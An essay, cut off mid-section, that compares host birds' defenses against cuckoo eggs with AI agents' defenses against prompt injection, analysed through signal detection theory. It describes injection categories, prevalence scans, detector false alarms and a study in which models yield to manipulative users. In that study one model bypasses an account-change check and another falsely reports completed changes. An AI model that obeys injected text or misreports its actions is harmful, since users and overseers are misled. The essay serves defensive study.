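# How animals resist deceptive signals, and what their defenses suggest for AI agents

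## Deceptive signals and the choice a receiver faces

A deceptive signal benefits its sender by leading the receiver to act against its own interest. Such signals are common in nature. Some harmless insects look like stinging ones, cuckoos lay eggs that resemble those of the birds that will raise their young, and some birds give alarm calls when no predator is near, then take the food that others drop. Many of the animals that receive deceptive signals have evolved defenses, and biologists have studied for decades how these defenses work and what drawbacks they have. AI agents, programs that read web pages, messages and files to carry out tasks for a user, now face a similar problem because some people write such material to mislead them.

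Biologists call a trait or act a signal only if it changes another animal's behavior and evolved because it does so. A wasp's yellow and black bands are a signal. An owl can find a mouse by its rustling in dry leaves, but the rustling isn't a signal because it doesn't benefit the mouse. When the sender is human, the corresponding test is whether someone produced the text or image to affect whoever reads or sees it.

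The definition of deception does not require intent, so it covers a hoverfly that fools a bird without planning to. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of how AI systems mislead people, takes the same approach, which it draws from research on animal signaling. Under its definition, a signal is deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that conflicts with the sender's, the receiver responds sensibly to that belief, and the response benefits or could benefit the sender. The survey is about AI systems as senders. For an agent receiving signals, harm is a more practical test than false belief, because the harm caused by an action is often easy to measure, while the beliefs of a bird or a language model are hard to establish. The benefit to the sender still matters. A web page with outdated opening hours misleads its readers, but it is wrong rather than deceptive because the owner gains nothing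 from the error.

Deceptive signals work in three main ways. In mimicry, the sender resembles something else that the receiver has reason to respond to. Many hoverflies have the bands of a wasp, though they cannot sting, and birds that have learned to avoid wasps avoid them too. The hoverfly is the mimic and the wasp is the original (biologists usually say "model", which could be confused with an AI model). A sender can also fake quality, in which case it is the kind of thing it appears to be but worse than it looks. Male fiddler crabs wave one huge claw at their rivals. In some species, a male that loses this claw grows a replacement of about the same length but with less muscle, and rivals seem unable to see the difference. Finally, a sender can exploit a sensory bias by supplying a stimulus that the receiver already tends to respond to for other reasons, without imitating any particular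 original. Some Australian crab spiders reflect ultraviolet light so strongly that the flower under them stands out more to honeybees, which favor conspicuous flowers and land beside the spider.

Many hoverflies have yellow and black bands like those of wasps. A bird that ignored the bands would no longer be fooled by hoverflies, but wasps would sting it. Any receiver that ignores a whole class of signals is not fooled by the fakes but loses the benefit of the genuine ones. As long as responding benefits receivers on average, natural selection preserves the response, and mimics continue to exploit it. When genuine and fake signals look alike, a receiver cannot avoid error. It can accept fewer fakes only by rejecting more genuine signals.

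### The acceptance rule

Engineers working on radar and psychologists studying perception developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to describe this kind of choice. A receiver observes some evidence x, such as the color of an egg or the wording of an email, and either accepts or rejects the signal. Accepting a fake is a false acceptance, and rejecting a genuine signal is a false rejection. Let p be the base rate, the share of received signals that are fake. Let A be the loss from a false acceptance and R the loss from a false rejection, each measured relative to the outcome of the correct decision.

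Accepting then costs A · P(fake | x) on average, where P(fake | x) is the probability that the signal is fake given the evidence. Rejecting costs R · P(genuine | x). The receiver does better to accept when

R · P(genuine | x) > A · P(fake | x).

Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on a probability, turns the odds that a signal is genuine into a product of two parts:

P(genuine | x) / P(fake | x) = [P(x | genuine) / P(x | fake)] · [(1 − p)/p].

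Putting the second line into the first and rearranging gives the rule. Accept when

P(x | genuine) / P(x | fake) > [p/(1 − p)] · (A/R).

The left side is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely a genuine signal is than a fake to produce this evidence. The right side is the skepticism threshold, the strength of evidence the receiver should demand. This threshold rises when fakes become more common or when acting on a fake becomes more harmful relative to missing a genuine signal.

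The bird "accepts" the hoverfly's bands by leaving the insect alone. The bird loses a small meal through a false acceptance but gets stung through a false rejection, so A/R is low, and the bird should avoid even a rather poor imitation. This is one explanation biologists offer for why many hoverflies are poor imitations of wasps. The bird does not have to calculate anything, since learning and selection can both bring behavior close to the rule.

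To find out how a real receiver behaves, researchers record H, the share of genuine signals that it accepts, and F, the share of fakes that it accepts. They convert each share with the function z, which gives the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area below it; z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Two measures follow:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The first, d′, measures sensitivity, which is how well the receiver tells genuine signals from fakes, wherever it sets its threshold. The second, c, measures bias, which is how reluctant the receiver is to accept signals overall. A negative c means the receiver accepts readily.

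Suppose a receiver accepts 90% of genuine signals and 20% of fakes. Its sensitivity (d′) is about 2.1 and its bias (c) about −0.2. If it becomes stricter without getting better at telling the two apart, it might accept only 5.5% of fakes, but it will then accept only 70% of genuine signals. Its d′ is still 2.1, but its c has risen to about 0.5, and it rejects three times as many genuine signals as before. Moving the threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other, because genuine and fake signals overlap in appearance and the same cutoff applies to both. A receiver with a d′ of 3 faces less overlap. It can accept 95% of genuine signals and about 9% of fakes, making fewer errors of both kinds than the first receiver made before it became stricter.

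If the evidence from genuine and fake signals follows normal curves of equal width, the rule also gives the best value of c, which is the natural logarithm of [p/(1 − p)] · (A/R), divided by d′. A negative c is the right setting when fakes are rare and do little damage, so it doesn't prove that a receiver is gullible.

### A language model as receiver

A language model is a program trained to continue text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, an email account or a command line, and run in a loop. It reads, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again until the task is done. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) describes web agents as systems that combine a developer's instructions with untrusted web content.

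All of this reaches the model as one stream of text. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the request and the page are both in the context window, the text the model processes at one time. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) explains that nothing in that text marks which parts the model should treat as instructions. Developers can label the parts and train models to respect the labels, but they have no reliable way to separate instructions from data.

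Adversarial content is text, images or data made to mislead an AI agent that reads them. Prompt injection is adversarial content containing instructions that the agent may follow as if they came from its user. In indirect prompt injection, those instructions are inside material the agent reads on the user's behalf. In biological terms, this is mimicry, because the injected instructions imitate the user's request. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns against expecting a one-time solution.

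An agent that reads a page thus has to decide whether to treat its claims as true and whether to treat any instructions there as binding. An agent that rejected every claim it found on the web would have no reason to read the web. Rejecting every instruction would limit it much less, but a user may well ask an agent to install a program by following the steps on the maker's site.

Adversarial content can also work without any instruction. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) sorts adversarial content into six categories by the part of the system it targets.

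| Category | Target | General form |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Commands in parts of a page that software reads and people do not see |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted framing or an air of authority, with no overt command |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False material in stores that the agent will consult later |
| Behavioral control | Action | Explicit commands to misuse the agent's abilities, for example to disclose private data |
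| Systemic | Groups of agents | Signals that push many similar agents into the same harmful move at once |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | Agent output that tires or misleads the person who checks it |

Semantic manipulation is the closest of these to an exploited sensory bias. Language models, like people, can give different answers to the same question when the wording changes, and a sender can choose the wording. Franklin and colleagues describe systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical than the other categories. Franklin has also written, in a post quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks. Both statements can be true, because a proof of concept shows that an attack can work without showing whether anyone uses it.

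### How often agents meet adversarial content

Recognizable prompt injections are rare on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of such attacks. They then checked the 27,860 matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials and news articles that only quote the phrases. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

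The researchers added cases from two search engines for internet-connected servers, which gave them 15,387 injections to classify, some under more than one heading. In 8,894 of them, the apparent aim was to disrupt the agent, usually by making it produce nonsense. 4,093 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, 3,096 to expose bots, and 1,521 to promote a product, a source or a person. Only 13 were attempts to obtain secret information. Some of the protective injections are hardly deceptive, such as "Do not train on this content," which is an open request.

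Later scans found similar results, with signs of growth. Google compared several editions of the same archive and found 32% more detections in its malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025, most of them crude. Andrews examined a tenth of the September 2026 edition, some 217 million responses, and looked only at headers, the technical lines that a server sends with a page and that browsers do not display. She found 7,959 sites that used headers to address AI systems, nearly all of them to point agents to another resource, such as a file written for them. Thirty sites attempted an injection, and 22 of those were playing pranks. Some attempts are more serious. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. *Prompt Injections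 Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) notes that white text on a white background, an old trick for fooling search engines, has turned up in a US court filing.

These counts are probably too low. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and a search for known phrases misses unusual wording and most other languages. A site can also show one page to an archive's crawler and another to an agent. Andrews came across 139 sites with a header that showed whether the visitor had been classified as an AI bot, so some servers already distinguish AI bots from other visitors, as this trick requires.

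The base rate is far higher where the sender can gain from one particular decision. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real resumes and flagged 2,030, about 1%, for text that software reads but a human cannot see. That is more than a thousand times the rate for web pages. The detector was right about 86% of the time in validation, so a few hundred resumes may have been flagged wrongly, but the paper still treats 1% as a lower bound because the detector will have missed others. More than 90% of the hidden passages were lists of skills, invented experience or phrases copied from the job advertisement, with no instructions, so they are faked quality rather than mimicry of the user's voice.

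Such passages defeat detectors that look for commands. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 resumes, of which 100 held hidden text. One, DataSentinel, caught 87 of the 100, but only 0.9% of its alarms were correct, compared with the 1% expected from flagging resumes at random. It must have flagged more than nine in ten of the clean resumes as well. DataSentinel was extremely skeptical but had no sensitivity to the difference between resumes with and without hidden text, so changing its threshold would not have helped. PromptArmor had the opposite fault. It flagged only about a dozen resumes, seven of them correctly, and missed the other 93 that held hidden text. The team's own two detectors check whether a person looking at the page could see the text, so they can separate a hidden list of skills from a visible one even when the words are identical. The comparison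 somewhat favors these two, because the 100 test cases were ones that both had already caught.

Under the acceptance rule, the difference in base rates greatly changes how much risk an agent should accept. If eight pages in a million are fake, an agent with no other evidence about a page should use it unless acting on a fake would do about 124,000 times as much harm as passing up a genuine page. A bad summary does not come near that ratio, though an emptied bank account might. For resumes, where the rate is one in a hundred, the ratio is only about 99.

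Neither base rate will stay constant, because senders respond to what works. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which injected self-promotion raised an applicant's ranking when few applicants used it and the candidates were of similar quality, but stopped working once it became widespread. Zhang and colleagues studied two collections of resumes. In the longer-running one, the share with hidden text was 0.6% to 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. They suspect it fell because applicants had become afraid of getting caught.

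## Reed warblers and cuckoo eggs: setting the skepticism threshold

The reed warbler is a small brown songbird that nests in reedbeds and usually lays four eggs. A female common cuckoo visits the nest in the afternoon, when the warblers are often away. In less than ten seconds, she removes one of their eggs and lays her own in its place. Her egg looks much like theirs and hatches sooner. The cuckoo chick, a few hours old and still blind, then pushes everything else out of the nest, and the warblers feed it for about five weeks.

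Reed warblers can protect themselves against cuckoos by throwing out an egg that looks wrong. But the eggs in a warbler's own clutch also vary, so a bird that rejects the oddest egg will sometimes destroy its own offspring. The warbler's skepticism threshold has to balance that risk against the risk of raising a cuckoo.

### How common cuckoos must be before rejection pays

In 1996 Nicholas Davies, Michael Brooke and Alex Kacelnik calculated that a reed warbler gains by rejecting eggs that resemble its own only where cuckoos lay in more than roughly 19% to 41% of nests. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, works through the payoffs, measured in surviving warbler eggs, behind the lower figure.

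| Policy | Nest with a cuckoo egg | Nest without one |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every egg | 0 | 4 |
| Try to reject the cuckoo egg | 1.75 | 3.6 |

A nest with a cuckoo egg holds three warbler eggs. Warblers that try to reject the cuckoo's egg pick the wrong egg 30% of the time, and the cuckoo chick then kills the brood. The other 70% of the time, they remove the right egg but crack an average of half an egg of their own, which leaves 2.5. Rejecters therefore keep an average of 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs. A nest without a cuckoo egg holds four warbler eggs. Davies assumes that the error rate there is also 30% and that each mistaken rejecter loses 1.2 eggs. The average is then (0.7 × 4) + (0.3 × 2.8) = 3.64 eggs, which he rounds to 3.6.

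Rejecting therefore saves 1.75 eggs in a nest with a cuckoo egg and costs 0.4 in a nest without one. If p is the share of nests with a cuckoo egg, rejection pays when

1.75p > 0.4(1 − p),

which means when p is above 0.4/2.15, or about 19%. (Without the rounding it is 17%.) The answer depends heavily on the loss in nests without a cuckoo egg. If every rejecter there lost 1.2 eggs, instead of three in ten, the threshold would be 1.2/2.95, or 41%, which is the top of the range.

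At Wicken Fen, the Cambridgeshire marsh where Davies and his colleagues have studied reed warblers since 1985, cuckoos laid in 22% of warbler nests in 1985 and 9% in 1986. The average for Britain was 6%. At these rates, a warbler should usually accept the eggs in its nest, and one that ends up raising a cuckoo may have followed the best available policy and been unlucky. Most warblers did accept, keeping 97% of the artificial eggs that researchers had painted to resemble warbler eggs and 81% of real cuckoo eggs.

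### Whether warblers reject their own eggs by mistake

Some biologists doubt that warblers mistakenly reject so many of their own eggs in nests without a cuckoo egg. The question is hard to settle because eggs also disappear when predators take them, when parents accidentally knock them out, and sometimes when cuckoos rob a nest without laying in it. In *Disappearance of eggs from non-parasitized nests of brood parasite hosts*, Stokke, Røskaft and colleagues put an upper limit on the mistakes by counting every loss of a single egg as a mistake. They followed nests without cuckoo eggs in eight populations of seven European species. Great reed warblers and reed warblers lost about seven eggs per hundred nests, and the other species lost less than one.

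In seven of the eight populations, cuckoos were common enough for hosts to benefit from rejecting eggs. The exception was a population of reed warblers in Spain, where cuckoos laid in 2% of nests and the break-even rate was between 2.9% and 23.3%. That range is wide because nobody knows what share of the birds try to reject eggs, and if only a few do, those few must be making all the mistakes. Stokke and colleagues also cite a 2010 experiment in which repeatedly showing reed warblers a cuckoo made them defend their nests more strongly but did not lead them to reject their own eggs.

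These counts would change Davies's answer. With a loss of 0.07 eggs per nest instead of 0.4, his threshold falls to about 4%, and British warblers would then be accepting more cuckoo eggs than is good for them. If only a quarter of the birds were rejecters, each would have lost four times as many eggs, and the threshold would be about 14%. The range of 19% to 41% therefore looks too high. Still, where cuckoos are rare, even very rare mistakes make acceptance the better policy. Lindholm (1999), in *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, considered a place where cuckoos lay eggs in 1% of nests and warblers correctly reject 19% of those eggs. A warbler there should accept every egg if trying to reject cuckoo eggs would make it throw out one of its own in more than about 1 in 190 nests that have no cuckoo egg.

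### How hosts move the threshold

No fixed threshold would suit reed warblers for long, because they may meet many cuckoos in one place or year and none in the next. The cuckoos that specialize on them live in small populations around scattered reedbeds, and in Lindholm's simulations, half of the populations founded by a single female died out within five years.

At Wicken Fen, cuckoos laid in more than a fifth of warbler nests in 1985 and in 1% in 2012. In *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, Thorogood and Davies (2013) tracked the warblers' response by adding artificial eggs that looked clearly different from the birds' own. The warblers rejected 31 of 42 in 1985–86, 32 of 126 in 1997 and 11 of 59 in 2012. They also attacked dummy cuckoos less often, but attacked dummy predators (jays and sparrowhawks) about as often as before. Most of the fall in rejection came within twelve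 years, which is too fast for genetic change alone, so individual birds were probably adjusting their behavior to the risk.

A warbler that keeps a foreign egg may well have recognized it. Lindholm worked at Llangorse Lake in Wales, where none of 329 recorded nests had a cuckoo egg. Some warblers there pecked hard at an artificial egg, up to 100 times in half an hour, and then kept it. When she instead used one of their own eggs, which they could break, and painted it brown, they rejected it about as often as the warblers at Wicken Fen did. The Welsh birds seem to have been about as good as the English ones at noticing an odd egg (their sensitivity), but they made less effort to get rid of it (their bias) in a place where it was very unlikely to be a cuckoo's.

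To adjust in this way, a warbler needs some sign of the current risk. Thorogood and Davies (2016), in *Combining personal with social information facilitates host defences*, tested two signs, a cuckoo at the warbler's own nest and the alarm calls of neighbors. They put a wooden cuckoo or a harmless wooden parrot at each pair's nest. At another time, they put one of these models on the neighboring territory and broadcast the calls that warblers make when they mob a cuckoo. They then painted forty brown spots on one of the pair's four eggs and came back three days later. Of 82 pairs, 14 had rejected an egg. Only pairs that had met a cuckoo in both places rejected eggs clearly more often than the control group. In a second experiment with 32 pairs, two sightings at the pair's own nest led to less rejection than one sighting there and one next door, so the number of sightings did not explain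 the result.

Each sign is weak on its own. Cuckoos look rather like hawks, and they sometimes inspect a nest without laying. A cuckoo at a neighboring nest may never come to this one. Together, the two signs are better evidence that a cuckoo is in the area and has found this particular nest. In the experiment, three of the 14 pairs also threw out an unpainted egg of their own, a mistake that is hard to detect in ordinary nests.

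Seeing a cuckoo does not always increase egg rejection. At Llangorse Lake, Lindholm displayed a stuffed cuckoo and played cuckoo calls for several hours a day, and rejection did not rise. In great reed warblers, a larger relative, the video recordings analyzed in *Egg mimicry not the sight of a common cuckoo is the cue* suggest that the egg's appearance triggers rejection.

A foreign egg is more direct evidence of danger than a passing cuckoo, and hosts that find one become stricter about the next. American robins reject most eggs of the brown-headed cowbird, which also lays in other birds' nests, but they reject deep blue eggs only about half the time. Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023), in *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, gave nesting robins an artificial egg that resembled either a cowbird's or a robin's. A day later they removed that egg, if it was still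 there, and added a deep blue one. The robins rejected the blue egg in 18 of 23 nests after a cowbird-like egg and in 9 of 20 after a robin-like egg.

In *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a larger shift in grey bushchats, a cuckoo host in China. The bushchats rejected a blue artificial egg in 1 of 18 nests when it was the first foreign egg they met, and in 6 of 11 nests after they had rejected a white one. The second group was further into incubation, which may account for part of the difference. *Experimental shift in hosts' acceptance threshold of inaccurate-mimic brood parasite eggs*, by Hauber, Moskát and Bán, reports that great reed warblers can adjust their decisions within a single laying period.

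In their mathematical model, Xu and colleagues assume that a bird becomes stricter after it discards any egg, including one of its own. With this kind of learning, a receiver that counts every rejection as a confirmed fake could grow steadily more skeptical without ever encountering a fake.

Skeptical animals can also treat harmless ones as threats. In southern Zambia, cuckoo finches lay in the nests of a small songbird, the tawny-flanked prinia. Female cuckoo finches look very like female southern red bishops, which do prinias no harm. The Conversation's *Things some birds will do to avoid a cuckoo finch* describes experiments in which prinias attacked dummies of both females but not of the brightly colored male bishops. They were also more likely to reject a foreign egg after seeing either female than after seeing a male bishop. Prinias can't tell the two females apart, but the resemblance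 doesn't make them trust cuckoo finches, because they treat both females as threats. The researchers suspect that this benefits prinias because cuckoo finches lay in their nests at a consistently high rate in the area.

### Language models that give way

An AI agent faces a choice like the warbler's when someone tells it that it is wrong, because the objection may be a correction or an attempt to mislead it. *Correction or Manipulation* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well seven language models distinguish the two. The objections in its tests come from the agent's own user, so the results do not carry over directly to web pages, but the study is useful because it reports sensitivity and bias separately.

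The team asked each model about 1,860 questions in law, health, science, mathematics and other fields, four times each, and kept those that the model answered the same way every time. From these it took up to 150 that the model got right and up to 150 that it got wrong. A simulated user then told the model to change its answer, using the same words to push for a wrong answer in the first group and the right one in the second. Some users simply disagreed, while others claimed expertise, cited a textbook or kept repeating the demand, but none gave an argument.

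Giving way means accepting the user's signal, so a model with good sensitivity gives way much more often to users who are right than to users who are wrong. The table compares users who simply disagree with users who cite a textbook.

| Model | Gives way to wrong / right user, plain disagreement | d′ | c | Gives way to wrong / right user, citation | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% / 40% | 1.63 | 1.08 | 14% / 70% | 1.58 | 0.28 |
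| GPT-6 Luna | 4% / 46% | 1.64 | 0.92 | 14% / 67% | 1.50 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% / 83% | 0.89 | −0.51 | 78% / 86% | 0.32 | −0.93 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56% / 84% | 0.85 | −0.56 | 81% / 91% | 0.44 | −1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% / 79% | 0.68 | −0.47 | 97% / 93% | −0.45 | −1.66 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74% / 90% | 0.62 | −0.95 | 74% / 86% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% / 99% | unreliable | unreliable | 96% / 98% | unreliable | unreliable |

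Llama gave way so often that its d′ and c mean little. Among the other models, the two GPT-6 models had by far the highest sensitivity (d′). Counting only corrected errors would have ranked them last, because they also resisted many users who were right. The d′ values may partly reflect differences in confidence, because a model's right and wrong answers belong to different questions, and it may give way more readily on the wrong answers partly because it was less sure of them to begin with.

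Whether a bias is sensible depends on how often users are wrong. Suppose that users challenge every answer equally often, that they are right whenever the model is wrong, and that both kinds of error do equal harm. DeepSeek was right on 1,053 of the 1,198 questions it answered consistently, so 88% of the challenges to it would be wrong. The formula for the best c then gives about 2.9 for plain disagreement, but DeepSeek's actual value was −0.47. Ministral 3B was right on only 555 of 1,186, so its best c would be about −0.2, and its actual value was −0.95. Real users probably object more often when a model is wrong, which would lower both of the best values. Even so, DeepSeek gave way far too readily for a model that was usually right.

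Five of the seven models were readier to give way when the user cited a textbook than when the user simply disagreed. Citations also lowered the sensitivity of four models, DeepSeek and the three Ministral models. The models could not look anything up, but the textbooks were real whenever the user was right and invented whenever the user was wrong, so a model that knew which books exist could have used the citation to do better. DeepSeek gave way to 97% of the wrong users who cited an invented book. More forceful wording made little difference, and for the GPT-6 models, stronger statements were slightly less persuasive than mild ones.

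A cuckoo at the nest is a useful warning sign for reed warblers because a cuckoo has to come there to lay. A citation that the receiver cannot check lacks that kind of link to what it is meant to show, since anyone can type the name of a book.

Basta and colleagues also tried to make three of the models more careful by instructing them to treat insistence, repetition or claimed expertise as a reason to check the answer again, and to change it only for an argument or fact that survived the check. The instruction mainly changed the models' bias. When users claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna gave way to fewer than 1% of those who were wrong, down from 7%, but also to only 32% of those who were right, down from 61%. Its d′ did not reliably improve, and fell when users simply disagreed. Ministral 3B hardly changed. Llama's sensitivity did improve when users cited a book, though it had given way to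 nearly everyone before the instruction. The instruction also told models to ask for the user's reasons, but the simulated users never answered. A real user with a good reason could have given it, so the test may exaggerate the instruction's drawbacks.

In a second study, the same seven models worked as customer support agents. A user asked to change the email address on an account, and company policy allowed this only if an automated line reported that the user had entered a valid code. Users applied the same sorts of pressure as before, except that they appealed to what other people think instead of plainly disagreeing. Five of the models never made the change without a valid code in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98% of the legitimate requests. The five included DeepSeek and Llama, even though Llama's readiness to give way had ruined its answers in the first study.

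The two smallest models failed in opposite ways. Ministral 3B changed the address in 13% of conversations where the user had not entered a code, mostly after the user claimed some authority. Ministral 8B did so in only 2.5%, but it refused half of the users who had entered a valid code and falsely told another 20% of them that it had changed the address. A test that counted only successful attacks would have made the 8B model look much safer than the 3B, even though it failed about 70% of legitimate users.

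The five successful models had evidence that settled the question and that the user was not supposed to control. No model in the first study had such evidence. This protection was weaker than it looks, because the line about the code arrived inside the user's first message and only a label marked it as coming from the system. None of the simulated users tried to forge such a label.

### When most alarms are false

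Many developers place a detector between an agent and the material it reads, which has its own threshold. Suppose one page in 1,000 is hostile, and a detector flags 95% of hostile pages and 2% of clean ones. This is a good detector, with a d′ of about 3.7. Out of 100,000 pages, it flags 95 of the 100 hostile ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged pages, about 4.5%, are hostile.

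If the agent discards every flagged page, it loses 21 clean pages for each attack it avoids. Discarding is therefore worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than about 21 times as much harm as losing a clean page. A missed attack is likely to be that harmful if the agent can send money, but this is doubtful if it only writes summaries. The table shows results for the same detector at the rates that Khodayari and colleagues found for web pages and Zhang and colleagues found for resumes.

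| Material | Share that is hostile | Share of flags that are correct | Discarding pays if a missed attack costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages in a public archive | 8 in 1,000,000 | 0.04% | 2,600 lost pages |
| The example above | 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 21 lost pages |
| Resumes | 1 in 100 | 32% | 2 lost resumes |

A stricter test for what counts as hostile would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks. If the developers moved the threshold until the detector flagged only 0.1% of clean pages, it would catch about 73% of hostile ones instead of 95%, assuming that the evidence follows normal curves. About 42% of its flags would then be correct.

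False alarms also add up over a long task. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of clean pages, an agent that reads 50 clean pages has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. If each alarm stops the task, the detector will stop most harmless tasks of that length. An agent can reduce this disruption by reading a flagged page with its other tools switched off, instead of discarding the page or giving up. A false alarm then does less harm, so weaker evidence is enough to justify the precaution.

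Some real detectors raise far more false alarms than the one in the example. DataSentinel, an extreme case, flagged nearly every resume in the test by Zhang and colleagues. An employer who discarded every resume it flagged there would discard more than 100 honest resumes for each one with hidden text, compared with 99 if they discarded all the resumes unread.

Developers can, like the warblers, set different thresholds for different conditions, such as a strict one for email from strangers and a looser one for an encyclopedia. This works for warblers partly because cuckoos know little about the threshold they face. The cuckoos at Wicken Fen probably declined because of poor food or conditions on migration. A cuckoo that arrived in 2012 could not have known that the warblers had relaxed, and it could not have learned much by watching them. In the 2016 experiments, Thorogood and Davies found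 that 2 of 10 pairs that mobbed a cuckoo later rejected an egg, compared with 3 of 8 pairs that did not mob, though these samples are very small. Someone who writes adversarial content, however, can try the same text on an agent many times, find out which sources it trusts most, and put the text there.

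## Egg signatures and nestling passwords: proving where a signal comes from

A stricter threshold is little help to a receiver that can hardly tell a fake from the real thing. The fork-tailed drongo, a songbird of sub-Saharan Africa, faces fakes that are nearly that hard to detect. African cuckoos lay in its nest, and a newly hatched cuckoo throws out the drongo's own eggs. Drongo eggs vary greatly from one female to the next. They may be white or reddish brown, and plain, speckled or blotched. Cuckoo eggs come in the same varieties, and researchers checking nests in Zambia sometimes missed a cuckoo egg until it hatched.

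In *When perfection isn't enough*, Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) measured how closely cuckoo eggs match drongo eggs. The average cuckoo egg and the average drongo egg differ in color by about an eighth of the smallest difference a drongo should be able to see. A statistical classifier that used both color and pattern correctly identified 65% of cuckoo eggs and 67% of drongo eggs, where guessing would get 50%. This accuracy corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.8.

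A drongo has better evidence than the classifier had, because it can compare an egg with its own eggs. Each female lays eggs of one color and pattern all her life, which biologists call her signature. A cuckoo egg would probably be accepted in some drongo's nest, but the cuckoo would have to lay it there. According to the University of Cambridge's *Cracking the great cuckoo cover-up*, individual cuckoos do not seek out nests that match their eggs.

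### How drongos pick out the foreign egg

Over four breeding seasons, Lund's team replaced one egg in each of 114 drongo nests with another drongo's egg, to stand in for a cuckoo's. Where they could, they chose eggs that resembled the host's, because drongos would have rejected nearly all randomly chosen eggs and the team would have learned little about how different an egg must be to be rejected. Within four days, the drongos had rejected 76 of the foreign eggs and kept 38.

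No single feature of the eggs explained these decisions well. The best predictor was an overall distance between the foreign egg and the host's own, based on five measures of pattern, such as the number of markings and how much of the shell they cover:

D = √[(h₁ − e₁)² + (h₂ − e₂)² + … + (h₅ − e₅)²]

The measurements of the host's egg are h₁ to h₅, and those of the foreign egg are e₁ to e₅. A large difference in any one of the five makes D large, so the feature that gives a fake away can differ from nest to nest. This suits drongos because no single feature consistently gives the parasite's eggs away. But D accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the drongos' decisions, so they probably also use cues that the team did not measure.

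The researchers then simulated 1,000 cuckoo visits. For each visit, they picked a real drongo egg and a real cuckoo egg at random, calculated the distance between them, and used the field experiments to predict whether the drongo would reject the cuckoo's egg. The predicted rejection rate was 93.7%. If every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo laid the average cuckoo egg, the predicted rate would fall to 35.9%. Most of the protection therefore comes from the differences among drongos' eggs, since cuckoos as a group have copied drongo eggs almost perfectly.

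The 93.7% rejection rate is a prediction based on only 28 cuckoo eggs. At that rate, a female cuckoo that lays 20 eggs a year would have 1.26 accepted and, after predators and other losses, would raise about one chick every four years. Yet African cuckoos are still common, so the drongos at this site may be unusually good at spotting foreign eggs. The contrast with uniform eggs is more reliable than either rate alone, because both calculations use the same cuckoos.

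Drongos seem to lose few of their own eggs to this defense. They threw one out in 6 of the 114 experiments, or about 5%. Combining that figure with the predicted rejection rate gives a d′ of roughly 3, compared with 0.8 for the classifier. The comparison is rough because one figure comes from experiments and the other from a simulation, but it shows how much a receiver can gain by checking for its own signature instead of looking for signs of a cuckoo.

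### Signatures in distinct types

Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, studied the zitting cisticola, a small warbler that makes few errors of either kind. Cuckoo finches lay in its nests in the same part of Zambia. The cisticola's own eggs are blue or white, with pale speckles, dark speckles or pale blotches, which makes six types.

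The team put another cisticola's egg in each of 90 nests. The birds rejected 51 of the 52 eggs that differed in type from their own and kept 35 of the 38 that were the same type. They threw out one of their own eggs only once.

A bird that follows this rule strictly will never reject its own eggs, because they are all of one type. If there are n equally common types, a random foreign egg has a 1/n chance of matching, or about 17% with six types. Dixit and colleagues used measurements of real cuckoo finch eggs to predict that zitting cisticolas would accept 15% of them and that tawny-flanked prinias, whose eggs vary continuously, would accept 35%.

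The paper presents this as a challenge to the expected trade-off between false acceptance and false rejection. The trade-off still applies to any receiver that only moves its threshold, but distinct types reduce the overlap between genuine and fake eggs. When eggs vary continuously, the oddest egg in a bird's own clutch may differ from the others as much as a fairly good fake does. Distinct types leave few eggs in between, so the bird can set its threshold in the gap. In the team's simulations, a population with two types did better at intermediate thresholds than a continuous population with the same total variation. The field evidence comes from only four host species, so some other peculiarity of zitting cisticolas could be partly responsible.

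### A password learned in the egg

Superb fairy-wrens, small Australian birds with dark, domed nests, have no defense against cuckoo eggs but sometimes reject cuckoo chicks (Langmore, Feeney and colleagues, 2012, *Learned recognition of brood parasitic cuckoos in the superb fairy-wren Malurus cyaneus*). The main threat is Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, whose chick pushes the young fairy-wrens out of the nest. The parents can then abandon the cuckoo and use the rest of the season to breed again.

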